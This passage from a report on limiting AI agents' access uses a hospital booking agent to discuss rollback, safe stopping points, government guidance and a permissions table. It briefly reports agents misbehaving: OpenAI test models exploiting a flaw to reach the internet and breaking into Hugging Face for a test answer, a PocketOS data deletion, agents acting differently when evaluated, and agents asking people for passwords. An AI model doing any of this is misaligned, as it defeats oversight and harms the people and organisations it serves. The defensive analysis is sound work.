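Wrongful refusals could be a bigger problem. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the others failed, because the first change created a new version. In another test, all five models requested two changes to the same ticket together, and the first change invalidated the approval for the second. The hospital should therefore track versions for each booking rather than for the whole table, because otherwise any patient who changed an appointment would block every repair in progress.

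Computer-checked proofs confirm that CommitGate's rule lets no change through without a complete justification. The proofs assume that every change goes through the check, that the services supply accurate facts, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. The check cannot correct an unwise approval.

### Undoing the damage

Once the script has stopped, the hospital can repair the script's changes in several ways, but most work only if staff prepared them in advance.

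| Method | How it works at the hospital | What it may fail to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | The database hides a deleted booking and keeps it for 48 hours | Anything nobody misses within 48 hours |
| Separate backup | Staff restore a copy held under an account the agent cannot use | Correct changes made since the copy |
| Staged change | The agent prepares changes on a copy, and software checks them before applying them | Errors that the check does not detect |
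| Compensating action | Staff book a new appointment and send the patient a correction | The original slot, if another patient has taken it |

Delayed deletion protects data only if the agent can't shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted records. Backups also need to be kept where the agent can't delete them, as the apparent loss at PocketOS suggests. Staff should also practise restoring backups, since an untested one may be incomplete.

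If the error is limited, staff can use the old values in the log to reverse only what the script did, which preserves later correct changes. They first have to check each booking for later changes by a patient or another program, because restoring the old value would overwrite them.

Staging avoids this work by catching mistakes before they take effect. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which holding an agent's outside actions for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. But staging also delays correct actions. If the hospital holds cancellations until morning, nobody can use those slots overnight.

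A rollback has to cover the agent as well as the database. If the agent has saved a note that two endoscopy bookings at the same time are always duplicates, it may repeat the damage the next night. But restoring an old conversation can make a used approval look unused, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend counting approval uses in a separate record that a rollback does not reset.

Some models also keep a temporary working state on the server that runs them. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the state left over from an abandoned line of work changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text of that work was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the state fixed every case.

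None of these methods reverses a disclosure, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not cover information already disclosed. The hospital also can't recover the weeks lost to a delayed biopsy. To prevent harms like these, the limit has to block the action before the agent takes it.

### Safe stopping points

Stopping a script immediately can also cause harm. For example, a script that moves an appointment releases the old slot, reserves the new one and then tells the patient. If staff stop it between the first two steps, the patient has no appointment. If they stop it after the new slot is reserved but before the patient is told, the patient arrives on the wrong day.

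*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares an escalator, which has a single stop button, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. Even an escalator can injure riders if it stops abruptly. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what that state is.

For the hospital's agent, a safe stopping point is one where:

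- every change it has started is either complete or fully reversed;
- no table remains locked, and no temporary permission or disabled safeguard remains in place;
- the log records what the agent finished and what it did not.

A database transaction provides much of this automatically. If the script releases one slot and reserves the other in a single transaction, and staff end its connection halfway through, PostgreSQL discards both changes. The message to the patient is outside the transaction, so the script should send it only after the move is permanent. A separate list of unsent messages lets staff send the message themselves if the script stops after the move but before sending it.

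Long jobs need frequent stopping points. If the script makes two changes a second in groups of 20 and checks for a stop order after each group, it stops within ten seconds. At the same speed, a single transaction covering 2,000 changes would take almost 17 minutes, and stopping it early would discard the correct changes along with the errors. Smaller groups let the script stop sooner, but leave staff with a partly finished job to sort out.

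How quickly to withdraw access also depends on the harm. If the agent is sending patient records to an outsider, the hospital should cut the network connection at once, because the loss grows every second and nobody can reverse it. If the agent is halfway through changing the structure of a database table, letting it finish may be safer. The hospital could set a deadline for each kind of job and have software undo the partial changes if the job isn't finished by then.

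When work resumes, the agent needs an accurate account of the interruption. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* distinguishes a command that never ran from one that started but did not finish. If the harness reports only "stopped", the model may run the script again and move the same appointments twice. Before rerunning the script, the agent should read the current dates from the database, using a new token that staff issue after fixing the fault.

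## What limits do governments, developers and researchers recommend?

The hospital still has to decide how much access its agent should have. Governments have published a lot of advice on this since late 2025, but very little of it is binding.

### The six-agency guidance

The most cautious advice comes from six cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the Australian Signals Directorate. Their voluntary guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), advises organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

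The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every change.

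The agencies warn that checking permissions only at start-up is itself a flaw, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. In another of their examples, an agent that sorts customer-support tickets keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, so an attacker who takes over its scheduling component can use account functions that should require a check at every request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

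The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and access only to the resources and operations its task requires, only while it needs them. A central service should check every request, and an agent should get credentials for a privileged action only when it needs to perform it. No agent should be able to change its own privileges.

The agencies want the people who design or run a system, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, with a person added when the stakes are high. The extra agents may add little if they all use the same model, because they could all make the same mistake. Human approval works only if reviewers catch dangerous requests, which most testers in Anthropic's experiment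 failed to do.

The agencies also advise classifying actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. They want organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

The agencies recommend keeping agents to low-risk tasks, but they acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence. Much of their other advice is needed because of such uses, since an agent limited to low-risk tasks would have no critical records to delete. The agencies do not specify what evidence would show that an agent is ready for a sensitive task, so an organisation that follows their recommendation cannot tell when to move agents beyond low-risk work.

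### Cyber defence and industrial control

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more positive about one sensitive use in its response to the OpenAI test in which agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had left some safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software hosted by OpenAI to help them reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to get the solution to the test.

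The agency concluded that agents could also become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. Its advice, which is also voluntary, encouraged organisations to use AI for cyber defence, but to start with lower-risk uses, isolate their agents and require approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. It also advised them to give an agent more autonomy only as they gain confidence in it.

A defensive agent almost always needs access to sensitive systems. To find an intruder at the hospital, it would need to read security logs from many servers, and to stop one, it might have to disconnect the appointment database. The hospital could let the agent read logs and raise alerts but require an engineer's approval before it disconnects anything. That would give the intruder more time while the engineer decides. If the agent could disconnect the database without approval, a false alarm could close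 the clinics.

Nine agencies from seven countries recommend a stricter design for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water-treatment plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the other seven. The agencies encourage owners to send data out of the control network for the AI to use, instead of giving the AI a standing connection to that network. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

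Owners should also be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, so staff at a hospital that adopted this advice would need to keep practising manual repairs.

These principles are voluntary. The hospital could adapt the one-way design by having the database export patient numbers, dates and clinics to a separate machine each evening. The agent would look for duplicates there and leave a list for staff to act on in the morning. The list could contain mistakes, but the agent would have no connection to the database, so it could not change a booking or repair a damaged index at 2 a.m.

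### NIST's unfinished work

In the United States, NIST is still working out how to apply access rules to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. It also asked whether an agent's permissions could change when it gets new tools, and how to link its actions to the person who authorised them. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

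The project aims to produce a practice guide with working examples, not requirements. It will initially cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

Companies gave NIST similar advice in response to a separate request about agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies including Okta and Cloudflare, which sell products for managing identity and access, supported unique agent identities, narrow authorisation and revocation at machine speed. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* also advises developers to keep agents' permissions separate from people's. When an agent acts for a user, AWS says that user's permissions should limit what the agent can do.

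In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* criticised several common shortcuts, including lending agents a person's credentials, giving them long-lived keys and relying too heavily on human approval. It compared constant approval requests to an attack in which criminals send sign-in prompts until the victim accepts one. It also warned that an agent can use a request for human input to ask for a password. The next post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

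NIST also publishes a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use. It plans to adapt the catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both versions as proposals on 20 October 2026, so they impose no access rules yet. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term in place of the old one.

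NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the same term. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. By that definition, the PocketOS deletion would probably count, but an agent obeying a prompt injection would not. The practices include technical controls, monitoring, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before an agent resumes work. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

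### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework written specifically for agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework first recommends that organisations assess the risks and limit agents' powers, then covers human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May update that added practical examples and advice on groups of agents, agents from other companies and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

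Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A Singapore hospital could therefore ignore the framework without penalty, but it could still be liable under other laws if its agent leaked patient records.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

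The oversight rule does not limit an agent's permissions or generally require a person to approve each action. An agent with an administrator's credential could satisfy this rule if staff could monitor the agent properly and stop it in time, although the Act has separate cybersecurity requirements.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The hospital's agent would probably not count as high-risk if it only maintained the database, but an agent that decided which emergency patients to treat first would.

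### Should agents have access to sensitive systems?

The six agencies' rule about low-risk tasks would keep agents out of sensitive systems for now. The hospital would go without some overnight repairs, but the argument for waiting is that some harms, such as a leak of patients' diagnoses, are permanent, and nobody can yet measure how likely they are. The agencies think gaps in current tests make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

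However, waiting can also harm patients. If a damaged index makes the database unusable at 2 a.m. and nobody repairs it, the clinics may open without a list of appointments. The alternative to an agent may be a tired engineer with an administrator's password, who can also make mistakes. A ban could lead staff to lend agents their own accounts. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing credentials with agents unless the secure option is also the easy one, and hospital staff might do the same.

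NIST and AWS instead favour giving agents narrow access that fits their work. If the hospital's agent can cancel only duplicate dermatology bookings during a ten-minute task, an error cannot affect oncology or continue after the task ends. Narrow access need not prevent useful work. In Santos-Grueiro's small test, coding agents completed as many tasks when a monitor withdrew temporary access as when it did not.

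The hardest problem for this approach is that an agent may exceed its limits. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential to gain more access. OpenAI's models exploited such a flaw, though this was in a test of their hacking ability with safeguards turned off.

A policy of keeping agents out has the same problem. OpenAI's models had no permission to enter Hugging Face in the first place. An agent allowed to edit only the canteen menu could still reach the appointment database with a password left in an old script. The hospital therefore has to isolate its agents and remove stray credentials even if it gives them only low-risk work.

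### Should access grow or stay fixed?

The six agencies also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation widens an agent's access in stages and narrows it again after failures. The Australian agency's July advice is similar. An organisation that also set a fixed ceiling could give the agent more access over time without ever letting it create accounts or delete backups. Shajari's scheme, which ties access to current evidence, is one way to do this.

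The argument for earned access is that a record of real work is better evidence than a guess made before deployment. If the agent proposes 500 cancellations and staff find all of them correct, they have some reason to let it cancel similar bookings without their approval.

But a good record is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. To be about 95% confident that fewer than one call in 100,000 is harmful, staff would need to check 300,000 calls and find no harmful ones. At 3,000 calls a night, that means checking every call for 100 nights. If the supplier replaced the model during that time, much of the evidence would no longer apply. The six agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when somebody is evaluating them. The hospital can reduce this problem by letting the agent earn access only to actions that staff can easily reverse.

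Parisel's "least autonomy" approach, described earlier, fixes permissions before deployment and takes into account what the agent could do through other agents. Staff can therefore examine dangerous combinations without time pressure. An attacker can't persuade anyone to widen the agent's access at 3 a.m. if the hospital has no procedure for doing so. Least autonomy can also mean not using an agent for part of the job. The six agencies suggest considering whether an organisation could reduce or eliminate a repetitive process. In the hospital's case, engineers could perhaps stop the booking import from running twice.

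But the hospital can't predict every repair it will need, so it has to choose between permissions that are too broad on most nights and ones that are too narrow to fix unusual faults without an engineer.

Fixed permissions need not repeat the mistake in the agencies' procurement example, because the harness can check every call against the list, including the current hourly count and whether the relevant ticket is open. But it cannot detect that the list has become too broad because the agent's job has changed, so staff need to review the list whenever that happens.

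The hospital could combine some of these approaches by fixing the full list of permissions at the design stage, then giving the agent only the ones it needs for each task. It would still have to decide whether the agent may work on live data from the start, and whether to ever give it more access if it has a good record.

### Limits for the hospital agent

The limits below set a fixed ceiling and give the agent access only while a relevant ticket is open. The numbers are illustrative, and the hospital would have to adjust them after testing.

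| Permission | Allowed | Allowed with approval | Never allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The error log; the patient number, date, clinic and status of bookings, for up to 2,000 patients a night | Booking records for more than 2,000 patients, for one named repair | Billing data, clinical notes, phone numbers, reasons for visits and stored passwords |
| Write | Cancelling up to 20 exact duplicates an hour, outside oncology and endoscopy, in a way that staff can reverse | Any change to an oncology or endoscopy booking; a larger batch of cancellations; deleting an old table after a backup | Changing or deleting logs, backups, repair scripts or the agent's own policy |
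| Execute | Tested repair scripts on the live database; new scripts on a test copy with no network access | A new repair script on the live database, in exactly the version that an engineer reviewed | A general interpreter with access to the live database; any program that can send data to an unapproved address |
| Reconfigure | Setting the connection limit between 100 and 300, at most twice a night | Other performance settings, with a stated value and a time when the old value returns | Accounts, roles, access rules, logging, backup settings and the agent's own limits |

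Approval here means that an engineer or the relevant clinic has read the exact request. A classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode could also screen the allowed actions, but a person would still have to approve those in the approval column. If nobody is available, the action waits until morning unless the delay would endanger a patient, in which case the harness calls the engineer.

None of the four approaches requires the agent to have any permission in the last column. They differ mainly over which live actions it may take without approval:

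| Permission | Keep agents out for now | Limit access to the task | Let the agent earn access | Fix the least autonomy at design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Only test data or an export with no sensitive details | Live booking fields for the open ticket | The error log first, then booking fields after a good record | Only the fields that the approved design lists |
| Write | None; the agent works on test data | Cancels duplicates while their ticket is open | Proposes cancellations, then makes five an hour, then 20 | None if staff can prevent duplicates or cancel them in the morning |
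| Execute | Scripts on a test copy only | The tested script that the ticket calls for | More tested scripts after supervised runs | A fixed set of scripts |
| Reconfigure | None | The connection limit, while a slow-server ticket is open | The same setting, with approval at first | None if ordinary software can adjust the setting |

The choice matters most for write permission. Suppose the agent finds 30 duplicate dermatology bookings at midnight. With task-limited access, it can cancel all of them by about one o'clock, and other patients can book the freed slots overnight. If it may only propose cancellations, the slots stay blocked until staff arrive, but staff can catch a mistake before a patient loses an appointment. The hospital could start with proposals, then let the agent cancel bookings directly in one clinic at a time, beginning where a lost appointment would do the least harm.

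The hospital may not need an agent to adjust the connection limit. A short program could raise the limit by a fixed amount when too many requests are waiting and lower it afterwards. Text in an error log could not redirect this program. But if a damaged index is causing the delay, raising the limit could make the server even slower, and an agent might be better at telling the two faults apart. The agent could diagnose the fault with only read permission and leave the change to the program or an engineer.
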